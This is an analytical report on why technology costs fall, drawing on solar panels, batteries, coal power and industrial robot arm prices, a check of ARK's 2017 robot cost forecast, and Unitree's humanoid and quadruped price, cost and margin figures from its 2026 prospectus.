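Improvements in energy density account for 48% of the decline in battery costs. Fitting more charge into the same can was the largest single source, at 38% of the decline, and the other gains in energy density came from better use of that charge and a slightly higher voltage. Cheaper materials contributed 39%, almost half of it from the cathode, the electrode that contains metals such as cobalt and nickel. Part of the cathode saving came from replacing some of the cobalt with cheaper metals. Changes in manufacturing costs contributed 14%, about half of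 it from larger factories. The 14% is the least certain of these estimates, with a range of 1% to 26%.

The table compares the broader causes in the two industries.

| Cause | Solar panels, 1980–2012 | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 30% |
| Learning-by-doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other or unclear | 12% | 14% |

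These shares depend on judgement. Nobody recorded why cathode materials became cheaper, so Ziegler and colleagues divided that saving equally between research, scale and other causes. Research still had the largest share in nearly all of the several extreme alternatives they tried. The low share for learning-by-doing is partly due to a narrow definition, which excludes anything learned on a pilot production line. Both industries are also highly automated, so they have fewer workers whose skill could improve.

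The unit of measurement matters when applying these results to robots. Solar panels are priced per watt and batteries per kilowatt-hour, so improving the product lowers its measured price. Nearly half of the savings in batteries came from such improvements. Forecasts of humanoid prices usually count dollars per robot, so a robot that works twice as fast does not count as cheaper. If research improves robots mainly by making them more capable, the cost of an hour's work will fall, but the price of the machine may hardly change.

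### Why complex products improve more slowly

One explanation for the wide spread of learning rates concerns how a product's parts depend on one another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a product as a set of parts, in which changing one part also affects the cost of some others. An attempt at innovation has four steps:

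1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that depend on it.
3. Draw new random costs for the whole group.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

Repeating this many times produces Wright's law, if the number of attempts grows in proportion to production. Costs fall quickly at first, when almost any change is an improvement, and then more slowly as better designs become harder to find. If each part affects d parts, including itself, the exponent of the curve is:

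b = 1 / (γ × d)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ at 1, a product whose parts are independent has a learning rate of 50%. If each part affects three, the rate is 21%, and if each affects five, it is 13%.

When parts depend on one another, a change to one affects the others, so it cuts costs only if it lowers the total for the whole group. Suppose each part's cost has already fallen to a tenth of its maximum. A random change to one independent part lowers its cost one time in ten, but a random change to a group of three interdependent parts lowers their total cost only about once in 220 attempts.

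The number of parts does not affect the long-run learning rate in this model, though products with more parts take longer to reach it. If some parts have more connections than others, the slowest-improving part eventually makes up most of the cost, and the product improves no faster than that part. Costs then also fall erratically, with long periods of little change between sudden drops.

The 2009 paper proposes ways to test this theory against real products but does not carry them out. Real engineers do not change parts at random, and there is no independent way to measure γ. The model agrees with a review of energy technologies by Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020). The review explains differences in learning rates by a technology's design complexity and by how much makers have to customise it for each buyer or site. Malhotra and Schmidt say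 solar panels, LEDs and electric vehicles are spreading fast enough to meet climate targets, while nuclear power, biomass power and carbon capture are not. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, complex technologies are very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so refining their designs takes a long time.

Customisation also slows learning, because when every site needs a different design, engineers can reuse only part of what they learned from earlier projects. Malhotra and Schmidt warn that global learning rates for complex and customised technologies may be much lower than early results in a local niche market suggest. This could apply to humanoids, whose early buyers are such a niche.

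### How raw materials can set a floor

Even a simple, standardised product may stop getting cheaper if it depends on a raw material whose price doesn't fall. Coal-fired electricity is a well-documented example. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) splits the cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, construction, and operation and maintenance.

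For decades, coal power plants became more efficient and cheaper to build, but both trends ended. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. The average plant reached 32% to 34% by about 1960, and average efficiency has stayed level since because higher steam temperatures and pressures brought smaller and smaller gains. Construction costs fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until about 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off.

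The price of coal had no long-term trend. McNerney and his co-authors point out that financial theory predicts this for a traded commodity, because traders could make easy profits if its price fell predictably. Farmer and Lafond estimate that fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power. Even if the plant and its staff cost nothing, the electricity would be only about 60% cheaper.

A raw material sets a firm floor under costs only when manufacturers cannot use less of it or replace it. Silicon was 37% of the cost of a solar panel in 1980. By 2012, manufacturers used about 84% less silicon for the same area of panel and paid 79% less per kilogram, and the cost of silicon had fallen from $10.88 to $0.14 per watt.

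### Which of these features a humanoid shares

A humanoid has many parts that depend on one another. A heavier hand needs a stronger elbow and shoulder, which add weight, so the legs need larger motors and the robot needs a bigger battery. In the model of interacting parts, this means a large d and a low learning rate. Designers can reduce this dependence by using the same few actuators throughout the body and standardizing how they connect, so that they can change one without redesigning the others. How far they can reduce it is uncertain, because a walking machine has little weight to spare.

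Other features of the body are more favourable to falling costs. Factories can build a whole humanoid, ship it in a box and test changes on the next batch, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant. Every buyer of a standard G1 gets the same machine. Humanoid output is still tiny, so economies of scale have barely started. In solar power, the largest savings from factory size came decades after the first commercial panels. Raw materials are unlikely to set a floor on costs soon, because even the cheapest R1 sells for about $180 per kilogram, far more than steel, aluminium or copper. Finished components that other industries have already made by the million could limit savings sooner, because robot orders add little to their suppliers' experience.

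Humanoid bodies therefore probably belong between solar panels and large power plants, closer to the panels. This placement is a judgement. Malhotra and Schmidt note that researchers measure complexity in several ways and have not yet worked out how those methods differ.

A humanoid needs different skills, safety arrangements and connections to other equipment in a warehouse than in a hospital, and two warehouses may differ almost as much. Someone has to set the robot up at each site and correct its mistakes. Wind power also combines a standard product with local work, and only the turbines have become cheaper. If robots follow the same pattern, a buyer who pays $10,000 for a robot and $10,000 to put it to work would save only a quarter of the total when the robot's price halves.

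## The price history of industrial robots and a forecast that can be checked

The industrial arm is more like a humanoid than any other product with a long price record. Both consist largely of motors, reducers, sensors and a controller, and both need setting up before they do useful work. Economists have traced arm prices back to 1978 in Japan and to 1990 in several other countries. In 2017 the investment firm ARK Invest used Wright's law to forecast what an arm would cost in 2025, and this experience-curve forecast can now be checked against the outcome.

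### Arm prices since 1978

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, calculated the average price of Japanese robots for each use by dividing the value of shipments by the number of robots. Welding robots became steadily cheaper between 1978 and 2017, while the price of assembly robots fell less. Adachi and colleagues attribute the fall for welding robots to better technology. Trade articles from 1975 to 1985 describe the adoption of numerical control and the replacement of hydraulic actuators with electric ones.

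Outside Japan, the main source of price data is an IFR survey that collected makers' list prices until 2005. Graetz and Michaels (2015) used these data in *Robots at Work* and found that list prices in the United States and five European countries roughly halved between 1990 and 2005. Adjusted for quality, they fell by almost 80%.

The size of the adjusted fall depends heavily on the starting year. Graetz and Michaels report a fall of only about 50% from 1993 to 2005. Together, the two figures imply that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 60% in the three years to 1993, and then by less than 6% a year for twelve years. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the whole period would have expected prices to fall much faster than one who started in 1993 would have.

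The adjustment relies on strong assumptions. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, explain that five multinational companies gave the IFR list prices for two models each. The IFR then assigned 20% of a robot's cost to the control unit, 40% to mechanical parts that improve and 40% to parts that do not, such as the casing. It assumed that control units became cheaper at the same rate as American computers. For the improving parts, it tracked payload, accuracy, speed and reach, and assumed that cost rises in proportion to each improvement. If better software made an arm more accurate at almost no expense, the index would therefore show a fall in the arm's price.

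The Bank of Japan publishes another quality-adjusted index, which starts in 1990. *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021) reports that this index fell quickly in the 1990s and more slowly in the 2000s, then stayed almost flat from 2010 to 2018. Fujiwara and colleagues compared the index with unadjusted prices and inferred that the quality of the average Japanese robot rose or levelled off in the 2000s and declined in the 2010s. If so, buyers in the 2010s paid less per robot mainly because they chose simpler robots. The inference is uncertain because the Bank gives few details of its method, and its index probably covers different robots than the unadjusted data.

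### Why average prices mislead

The IFR no longer publishes a quality-adjusted index, so recent studies mostly rely on average prices. Jurkat and colleagues calculated these for several markets by dividing total sales by the number of robots delivered. The table shows some of their results in thousands of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Market | 1990 | 2000 | 2007 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
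| Germany | 99 | 49 | 64 | 79 | 50 |
| North America | 112 | 79 | 66 | 58 | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 86 | 54 | 47 | 46 | no data |
| South Korea | no data | 28 | 33 | 30 | 22 |
| China | no data | no data | 51 | 29 | 32 |

The average German robot cost about the same in 2019 as in 2000, but its price varied widely in between, partly because of exchange rates. Between 2001 and 2004 the German average rose by 39% in dollars, but the euro also rose by 39% against the dollar, so the price in euros did not change.

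Other jumps in average price probably reflect changes in which robots people bought. South Korea's average fell from $44,300 in 1996 to $19,450 in 1997, then rose to $41,230 in 1998. Italy's rose from about $66,000 in 2001 to $173,000 in 2008. Individual models are unlikely to have changed price this much. Fujiwara and colleagues found that in Japan, robots for measurement and inspection cost about twelve times as much as robots for tightening screws. A few large orders for an expensive type can therefore raise a country's average.

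The same effect can lower the world average price. China's share of installations rose from 54% in 2024 (The Robot Report's *IFR*, 2025) to 59% in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). If a robot cost $32,000 in China and $50,000 everywhere else, this shift would cut the world average price by about 2% in one year, even with no change in either price.

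Mou (2025), of the market research firm Interact Analysis, reports in *Global Industrial Robot Shipments Declined in 2024, Recovery Expected in 2025* that average revenue per robot fell from about $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, with a brief rise during the supply shortages of 2022. Figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) imply a higher price. In January 2026, the IFR's *Press Releases* page listed the value of the world's yearly installations as a record $16.7 billion, when the latest annual count was 542,000 robots. Dividing the value by the count gives about $31,000 per robot.

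Interact Analysis counted 505,000 robots in 2024, which at $25,600 each gives a market value of about $12.9 billion. The IFR's count is only 7% higher, but its market value is 29% higher. The two organisations may define industrial robots differently or value sales at different points between the maker and the final customer. Comparing Interact Analysis's 2018 price with the IFR's 2024 price would show almost no change in six years.

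Collaborative robots, or cobots, are also lowering the average price. These arms are designed to work near people without a safety cage, so they are closer to humanoids than welding arms are. Makers sold around 57,000 cobots in 2025 for just over $1.2 billion, or about $21,000 each, according to Industrial News' *Cobot shipments forecast to almost double*. Mou reports that their average price fell by 6.4% in 2023 and 4.1% in 2024, faster than the price of other arms, largely because low-cost specialists entered the market. Interact Analysis' *Annual industrial robot shipments ‘will reach more than 760k units in 2030’* (2026) forecasts that cobot shipments will grow by 17.4% a year until 2030, compared with 5% for ordinary jointed arms. Cobots would then make up about 17% of shipments, up from 10%, which would lower the average price further.

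### ARK's forecast for 2025

*Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017) presents ARK's forecast, which the firm updated in January 2019. Korus estimated a learning rate of roughly 50% from past production and prices, so ARK expected the cost of a robot to fall by 50% to 60%, to less than $11,000 in 2025. It also expected yearly sales to rise from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million.

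Korus contrasted this with a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast of roughly $24,000. As Korus describes it, BCG expected material costs to slow and then stall the fall in prices. Korus replied that new manufacturing methods would overcome this limit, and gave the example of 3D printing, which could cut material use by up to 75%.

| | ARK's forecast for 2025 | BCG's forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
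|---|---|---|---|
| Price per robot | Under $11,000 | About $24,000 | About $25,000 (Interact Analysis, projected from 2024) or $31,000 (IFR, 2024) |
| Robots sold in the year | 3.4 million | Not given | About 550,000 (Interact Analysis) or 600,000 (IFR) |

ARK's forecast price was less than half the actual price, and its sales forecast was more than five times actual sales. Even the IFR's forecast for 2029, 806,000 robots, is less than a quarter of what ARK expected for 2025.

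BCG's forecast was much closer than ARK's to actual prices. Korus does not say whether either forecast allows for inflation, and American consumer prices rose by about 30% between 2017 and 2025. If both forecasts were in 2017 dollars, BCG's would be about $31,000 in 2025 dollars and ARK's about $14,000. BCG's would then be close to the IFR's average rather than Interact Analysis's, and ARK's would still be far too low.

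### The learning rate that installations imply

Calculating a learning rate for 2018 to 2024 requires cumulative production in both years. The IFR's count of robots in use leaves out older robots because, according to Jurkat and colleagues, the IFR assumes that factories scrap every robot after 12 years.

The number of industrial robots in use rose from just under 2.5 million in 2018 to 4.66 million in 2024, an increase of about 2.2 million. About 0.7 million robots installed between 2007 and 2012 dropped out of the count during that time, so factories must have installed about 2.9 million new ones. Nobody knows exactly how many robots factories had scrapped before 2018, so the table gives results for three possible values. The table uses Interact Analysis's prices, which fell by 18%, or by 34% after adjusting for American inflation of about 25%.

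| Robots scrapped before the end of 2018 | Cumulative production, 2018 | Cumulative production, 2024 | Doublings | Learning rate | Learning rate after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million | 5.4 million | 1.1 | 16% | 31% |
| 1 million | 3.5 million | 6.4 million | 0.9 | 20% | 38% |
| 2 million | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | 0.7 | 24% | 44% |

The estimate in the first row is a lower limit, since Japanese factories were already buying robots in the 1970s. All the estimates are below ARK's 50%, but the inflation-adjusted ones are not far below it. The estimates are also sensitive to small price errors because they rest on about one doubling. In the middle row, an error of 5% in either average price would move the 20% estimate by about five percentage points.

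The calculation probably overstates how fast arms became cheaper to make. Mou reports that fierce competition reduced makers' margins and that many newer brands gave up profit to win market share. If the average gross margin fell from 35% to 30%, the unit cost would have fallen by only 11%, and the 20% in the middle row would become 13%.

A weaker yen may also have lowered the dollar price. Japanese makers earned 47% of the world's robot revenue in 2024, by Mou's figures, and the yen lost about 27% of its value against the dollar between 2018 and 2024. If Interact Analysis converted sales at each year's exchange rate, a Japanese arm whose yen price had not changed would appear about 27% cheaper in dollars.

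Learning rates from robot arms would therefore give a forecaster little guidance. Unitree's $13,500 G1 would cost about $2,400 after ten doublings at a learning rate of 16%, but about $41 at a rate of 44%, which is less than the cost of its battery.

### Why ARK's forecast missed

Korus supported the 50% learning rate with a chart in which robot prices fell by roughly half in a decade. Among the country averages, only China's came close to halving, with a 44% fall between 2007 and 2017. Over the same years the average price fell by 13% in North America, 9% in South Korea and 2% in the United Kingdom, and rose by 23% in Germany, though 2017 was an unusually expensive year there. The Chinese figures are the IFR's own estimates, while national robot associations reported the others. A growing share of sales in China, where robots were cheaper, would have lowered a world average much faster than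 the price of a typical arm. The Bank of Japan's index was also flat for most of that decade.

Korus did check whether prices had fallen because makers' margins had shrunk. Gross margins had been fairly stable, which suggested that prices had fallen because costs had. Korus then assumed that margins would not change much in the next few years. The price war that Mou describes shows that this assumption failed too. But the price war cannot explain why the forecast was too low, since thinner margins made robots cheaper.

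The forecast also started from a lower price than Interact Analysis's 2018 average of $31,100. A fall of 50% to 60% to $11,000 implies a starting price of $22,000 to $27,500 per arm. That gap alone would make every later price on the curve 12% to 29% too low.

The arithmetic does not support the explanation that ARK's price forecast failed only because sales grew so slowly. If sales had grown at a steady rate from 380,000 to 3.4 million, factories would have installed about 12.6 million robots between 2018 and 2025. They had probably bought 3 to 4 million before then, so cumulative production would have doubled more than twice. At a learning rate of 50%, the price would have fallen by 76% to 81%, much more than ARK forecast.

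Factories installed just under 4 million robots in those eight years. That is about one doubling, which at a 50% learning rate would have cut the price by 49% to 57%. Sales were therefore high enough to produce almost exactly the fall ARK expected, if its learning rate and starting price had been right.

ARK's sales forecast also had problems. It had sales rising ninefold while the price fell by 50% to 60%, which implies that each 1% cut in price raises sales by 2.4% to 3.2%. Adachi and colleagues estimate that in Japan a 1% lower price raised the number of robots in use by 1.54%. At that rate, ARK's forecast price cut would have raised sales to between 1.1 and 1.6 million robots a year. The comparison is rough because the Japanese estimate covers a different country and period and counts robots in use, not yearly sales.

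Korus estimated how sales respond to lower prices using only data from the 2010s. According to Korus, lower prices before 2000 caused total spending on robots to shrink. A forecast based on the earlier data would have shown much slower sales growth.

Korus made these errors even though industrial robots had decades of production and price data, far more than humanoids have.

### The cost of putting an arm to work

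Besides the arm, a buyer pays for tools, safety barriers, software and integration, the engineering that fits the robot to its task. Jurkat and colleagues cite an IFR estimate that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of a complete system. With an average arm at $25,600, the rest would cost about $51,200.

A cheaper arm lowers the cost of the whole system by a smaller percentage, because the other costs remain. If the arm cost a third of the total in 2018, the average system cost about $93,300, including $62,200 for everything else. With those other costs unchanged, the fall in the arm's price to $25,600 would have cut the total by only 6%. ARK's $11,000 arm, which is 65% below the 2018 average, would have cut it by 22%.

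| | Arm | Everything else | Total | Change from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $31,100 | $62,200 | $93,300 | |
| 2024, other costs unchanged | $25,600 | $62,200 | $87,800 | −6% |
| ARK's 2025 price, other costs unchanged | $11,000 | $62,200 | $73,200 | −22% |
| 2024 arm, other costs halved | $25,600 | $31,100 | $56,700 | −39% |

Halving the other costs would therefore save buyers more than making the arm almost free, which would still leave them paying $62,200.

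Korus expected these costs to fall as well, because better cameras and machine learning would let robots work outside safety cages with little or no programming. Some of this has happened. Cobots work without cages, and the IFR wrote in September 2026 that easier programming and integration were reducing the cost of deployment, though it gave no figure. Integration is hard to track with a price index because each project is different, so there is no standard unit to price from year to year.

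Sales are only indirect evidence of how integration costs have changed. Yearly installations rose by about 58% between 2017 and 2025. If buyers responded to price as Adachi and colleagues measured in Japan, the fall in the arm's own price since 2018 would explain a rise of about 38%. Cheaper integration could account for some of the difference, but so could rising wages, Chinese industrial policy or the growth of electronics and battery factories. Installations would probably have grown much faster if the cost of integration had collapsed.

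Humanoid makers hope to avoid most of this expense, since a robot shaped like a person should need less special equipment. If they succeed, a forecast based on past arm prices will overstate the cost of automating a job. Otherwise, a company that bought a G1 for $13,500 and spent only half as much on integration as the average arm buyer would pay $25,600 in total, nearly twice the price of the robot.

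## What humanoid makers' accounts show about price and cost

Price records for robot arms don't include the makers' costs, but one humanoid maker, Unitree (宇树科技), has published data on both price and cost. *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, the prospectus for its stock market listing in Shanghai in August 2026, gives unit sales, revenue and cost of sales for 2023 to 2025, separately for humanoids and four-legged robots. The three-year totals of 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 four-legged robots match those in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*.

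Dividing cost of sales by the number of robots sold gives the unit cost.

| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Revenue (million yuan) | 2.97 | 107.3 | 867.8 |
| Cost of sales (million yuan) | 0.37 | 33.0 | 319.6 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Unit cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |

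In 2025 the average humanoid sold for about $24,000, and its cost of sales was about $8,900. That cost covers materials, assembly, factory overheads and warranty repairs, but not research, advertising or office staff.

From 2023 to 2025, Unitree's average humanoid price fell by 72%, while its unit cost fell by only 16%. Between 2023 and 2024 the price more than halved while the cost rose by 9%, so the fall in price came entirely from a lower margin. Between 2024 and 2025 the unit cost fell by 18,800 yuan, only about 20% of the 94,000-yuan fall in price. Unitree warns that its 2023 figures are not comparable with later ones, because hardly anyone else was selling humanoids then and the five robots it sold fetched unusually high prices.

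### Fitting the curve

Unitree had sold 417 humanoids by the end of 2024 and 5,632 by the end of 2025, which is 13.5 times as many, or 3.76 doublings. The unit cost fell to 76.5% of its earlier level over the same period. Spread evenly over the doublings, this means each doubling multiplied the cost by 0.765^(1/3.76), or 0.931, for a learning rate of 6.9%. The price fell to 63.9% of its earlier level, which gives a learning rate of 11.2%.

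The table repeats the calculation for other starting years and wider definitions of experience. Unitree's quadrupeds share some parts with its humanoids, so they arguably count as experience too.

| What counts as experience | Period | Doublings | Fall in price per doubling | Fall in unit cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 2023–2024 | 6.4 | 12.1% | −1.4% (a rise) |
| Humanoids | 2024–2025 | 3.8 | 11.2% | 6.9% |
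| Humanoids | 2023–2025 | 10.1 | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| Humanoids and quadrupeds sold since 2023 | 2024–2025 | 1.9 | 21.3% | 13.3% |
| The same, plus 3,000 earlier quadrupeds | 2024–2025 | 1.6 | 24.2% | 15.2% |

The price column for humanoids alone looks like a textbook experience curve, with prices falling a steady 11% to 12% per doubling whichever year it starts from. The steadiness is coincidental, since unit cost rose in one year and fell in the next. Most of the price decline came from a shrinking margin, which a forecaster with only the price list would have missed.

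The last row needs a guess at how many quadrupeds Unitree sold before 2023, because sales began in 2017 and its accounts begin in 2023. A total of 3,000 is plausible. *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* (Cheng) reports that company revenue in 2022 was at least 100 million yuan, which at 2023's prices and product shares would mean about 2,000 quadrupeds in that year alone. If the total were 10,000, the rate would be 19%.

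The 13% rate for humanoids and quadrupeds together and the 7% rate for humanoids alone give similar forecasts for the near future, because the combined total takes longer to double. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, has set a target of 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids for 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). If the company makes 15,000, along with 30,000 quadrupeds, the forecast unit cost is about 53,600 yuan counting humanoids alone and 52,300 yuan counting both. The forecasts would diverge only if sales of one kind of robot grew much faster than sales of the other.

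Counting robots built instead of robots sold makes little difference. Unitree built 6,270 humanoids in the three years, some of which were still in stock or awaiting the customer's acceptance. Based on production, the 2024–2025 learning rate for cost is 7.4%.

### Large and small robots in one average

The five humanoids of 2023 were all early versions of the H1, a full-size machine. The smaller G1 went on sale in May 2024 and soon outsold it. According to the prospectus, the G1 has a lower price, unit cost and margin than the H1, so its sales lowered all three averages.

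Unitree's average cost per humanoid rose to 80,100 yuan in 2024, even though many of the robots sold that year were cheaper G1s. The year's H1s must therefore have cost more than 80,100 yuan each on average, up from 73,200 for the first five. The H1's cost rose as Unitree made more of them, possibly because later H1s were better machines than the early version.

The shift from the H1 to the G1 could also explain the whole fall in average cost in 2025. If an H1 cost a hypothetical 120,000 yuan to make and a G1 cost 55,000, the average would be 80,100 yuan when 39% of the robots were H1s and 61,300 when 10% were. With both models' costs fixed, that change in share would produce a learning rate of 6.9% without any learning. Unitree attributes part of the saving to better production methods and cheaper purchasing, which is likely true, but the prospectus's cost tables combine all humanoids, so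 readers cannot tell from them how large that part is.

Starting prices are a poor guide to the average price. At an online investor meeting in August 2026, Unitree's Wang Xingxing gave starting prices of 85,000 yuan for the G1 and 29,900 yuan for the R1 Air (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Unitree's average humanoid in 2025 sold for almost twice the G1's starting price, so many buyers probably chose developer versions or the H1. The R1 Air starts at less than half the average *cost* of a 2025 humanoid. As the R1 takes a larger share of sales, Unitree's average price will drop steeply even if no model becomes cheaper to build.

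Unitree's average humanoid price seems to have fallen much faster in the first half of 2026, most likely because a small, cheap robot entered the average. The company took in 1.152 billion yuan and shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in that period, according to 凤凰网's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026), a Phoenix news site article that takes the shipments from the research firm Counterpoint. If humanoids brought in 52% of revenue, as in 2025, their average price was about 85,000 yuan, half the 2025 figure, after little more than one further doubling of cumulative output. That would be a learning rate of 44%. If they brought in 70%, the price was about 115,000 yuan and the rate 27%. Both estimates are rough because shipments run slightly ahead of recorded sales, but both are well above the 11% that Unitree's price curve gave a year earlier.

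### How far three years of data can reach

The three years give two yearly changes in unit cost, a rise of 9% and a fall of 23%. Fitting the error model that Lafond and colleagues used for other technologies to these changes gives a learning rate of under 1% and yearly shocks of about 28%. Because the shocks are estimated from only two changes, a 95% interval multiplies the error by 12.7, from Student's t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96.

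If Unitree's cumulative output doubles ten more times over ten years, to about 5.8 million humanoids, the 95% range for the unit cost runs from roughly 1/170,000 of the central forecast to 170,000 times it. The top of that range, about ten billion yuan per humanoid, is implausible. The calculation shows only that the data don't limit how wrong the forecast could be.

Dropping 2023, in line with Unitree's warning, leaves two data points. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the size of the cost shocks has to be estimated from another technology. With shocks typical of solar panels, about 14.5% a year, the central forecast after ten doublings is 30,000 yuan, with a 95% range of 9,300 to 97,000. At the top of that range, a humanoid would cost 60% more to make than it does now. Solar panels were a mature product with one basic design, and humanoid costs will probably be more erratic,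 so the range should be wider.

### The same calculation for quadrupeds

Unitree's quadrupeds have a longer history and far larger sales, though the accounts cover the same three years.

| Unitree quadrupeds | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Unit cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Gross margin | 43.71% | 51.65% | 56.72% |

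The unit cost of Unitree's quadrupeds fell by 39%, but their price fell by only 21%. Unitree passed nearly all of the saving on to buyers, with the cost falling by about 8,400 yuan and the price by about 8,000, but the price started higher, so it fell by a smaller percentage. Prices therefore understate how fast production costs fell for Unitree's quadrupeds and overstate it for its humanoids. Counting only quadrupeds sold since 2023, the learning rate over the two years is 13.5% by cost and 6.6% by price.

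The missing early sales matter more here because the starting total is so small that a few thousand robots would change it substantially.

| Quadrupeds sold before 2023 (assumed) | Learning rate for cost, 2023–2024 | 2024–2025 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| 3,000 | 25% | 11% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 15% | 25% |

Every row shows a slower fall in 2025 than in 2024. A curve fitted at the end of 2024 would have predicted a 2025 cost of 8,900 to 11,400 yuan, but the actual cost was 13,100 yuan.

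Product mix also affects these figures. According to the prospectus, the cheap Go2 took a larger share of sales in 2024 and lowered the average price, while the industrial B2 models later raised the average margin. The average quadruped sold for 27,200 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, by Cheng's figures, and for 30,300 over the full year, so those sold in the last quarter must have been much more expensive. Unitree notes that many institutions buy or take delivery late in the year, which would favour the industrial models, so the average can change by 11% depending on which months it covers.

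The quadruped record is still the better guide to what Unitree can do. Quadruped costs fell in both years, on a product the company had already been making for some time, and the rate of 13% to 18% is close to the 16% to 24% calculated from arm prices before adjusting for inflation.

### Where the savings came from

Unitree itself designs and assembles its expensive parts (motors, reducers, joint modules and laser scanners), and buys in simpler items such as circuit-board assembly and moulded plastic. According to 郑, Wang told investors that this lowered purchasing and manufacturing costs, and that larger orders gave the company more bargaining power with suppliers. Someone in the industry told Cheng that Unitree can build a quadruped for less than some rivals charge for a comparable one.

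Unitree used parts designed for its quadrupeds in its humanoids. This is probably why the first five H1s cost only 73,200 yuan each, when a hand-built prototype with custom parts would normally cost many times more. It also means that Unitree's humanoid cost curve omits some of the early decline, which had already happened with quadrupeds. A company without a quadruped business would start at a higher cost and might show a faster early decline.

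Assembly is mostly by hand. At the end of 2025, the original value of Unitree's machinery was 13 million yuan, less than 1% of that year's revenue. That year the company paid 68 million yuan to contractors who supply assembly workers. Hand assembly suits a product whose design changes every year, because a new model can make an automated line obsolete.

The accounts allow one direct comparison with Wright's original finding, which concerned labour. Direct labour in the cost of sales fell 51%, from about 3,930 yuan per robot sold in 2023 to 1,910 in 2025. That is a fall of about 18% for each doubling of cumulative robot sales since 2023, close to the 20% that researchers found for aircraft. The true gain may be larger, because humanoids made up a far larger share of the total in 2025. Fees for contract workers fell less, by 42% per robot built, which gives a rate of 13%.

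Labour, however, is a small part of Unitree's costs. It fell from 14% of the cost of sales in 2023 to 8% in 2025, while materials rose from 73% to 82%. Eliminating assembly labour would make the robots only about 8% cheaper to produce, so further large savings have to come from using fewer, simpler or cheaper parts. Unitree reports that the market prices of its main materials were broadly stable over the three years, which suggests that the savings so far came mainly from design and in-house production.

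Unitree has not published a breakdown of what lowered its costs, like the ones Kavlak's and Ziegler's teams made for solar panels and batteries. Its managers' explanations at a share sale are also likely to favour causes that rivals cannot copy. Automation has barely begun, so its savings are still to come. The company plans to spend 624 million yuan of the proceeds on a factory.

### What a 63% margin means for future prices

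A high margin lets the price fall even if the unit cost doesn't. UBTECH had a gross margin of 37.67% across all its products in 2025. If competition pushed Unitree's humanoid margin down to that level and the unit cost stayed at 61,300 yuan, the average price would drop from 166,400 to about 98,300 yuan, or 41%. At a learning rate of 6.9%, it would take more than seven doublings to cut the price that much through lower costs alone.

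A price fall that comes from a shrinking margin can happen only once. A forecaster who fitted a curve to prices during that fall would project the same steep decline past the point where the maker had no margin left to cut.

The squeeze has started. Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August 2026, after an offering at 150.80 yuan each, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). The company's first quarterly report as a listed company, in October, showed the following for July to September:

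- Revenue rose 70% from a year earlier, to 665 million yuan.
- Net profit fell 17%, to 113 million yuan.
- Research spending rose 250%, to 127 million yuan, or 19% of revenue.

Unitree's gross margin across all products fell from 58.42% to 50.58% over the first three quarters of the year, by 凤凰网's calculation. The report does not separate the effects of prices and costs. 胡 (2026) notes in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* that some humanoid models have become cheaper across the industry, and Unitree itself cut the R1's price in June. Selling more low-margin models would also lower the average margin, as would higher prices for memory chips, which Unitree singled out in its prospectus as having risen sharply.

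Research spending limits how far Unitree can cut prices by accepting a lower margin. Its profit before tax in the third quarter was 112 million yuan, according to *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026), a report by the financial news site Caixin (财新网). A 17% cut in all its prices, with no extra sales, would have wiped that out. Unless Unitree sells many more robots or spends less on research, it therefore has much less room to cut prices without cheaper manufacturing than a 50% gross margin suggests. It intends to spend more on research, and almost half of the 4.2 billion yuan of projects in its prospectus is for the AI models that control the robots.

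The unit cost excludes that research spending, although buyers eventually have to pay for it. In 2025 the spending came to about 5,100 yuan per robot sold, including quadrupeds, and that figure is rising quickly.

### Who is buying

Unitree's customers are mainly universities, research institutes, technology companies and organisers of shows. Its five largest customers accounted for only 12% of revenue in 2025, and 44% of sales were abroad. Cheng attributes much of that year's jump in sales to Unitree's robots dancing on Chinese television's Spring Festival gala, which led to orders for performances and exhibition guides.

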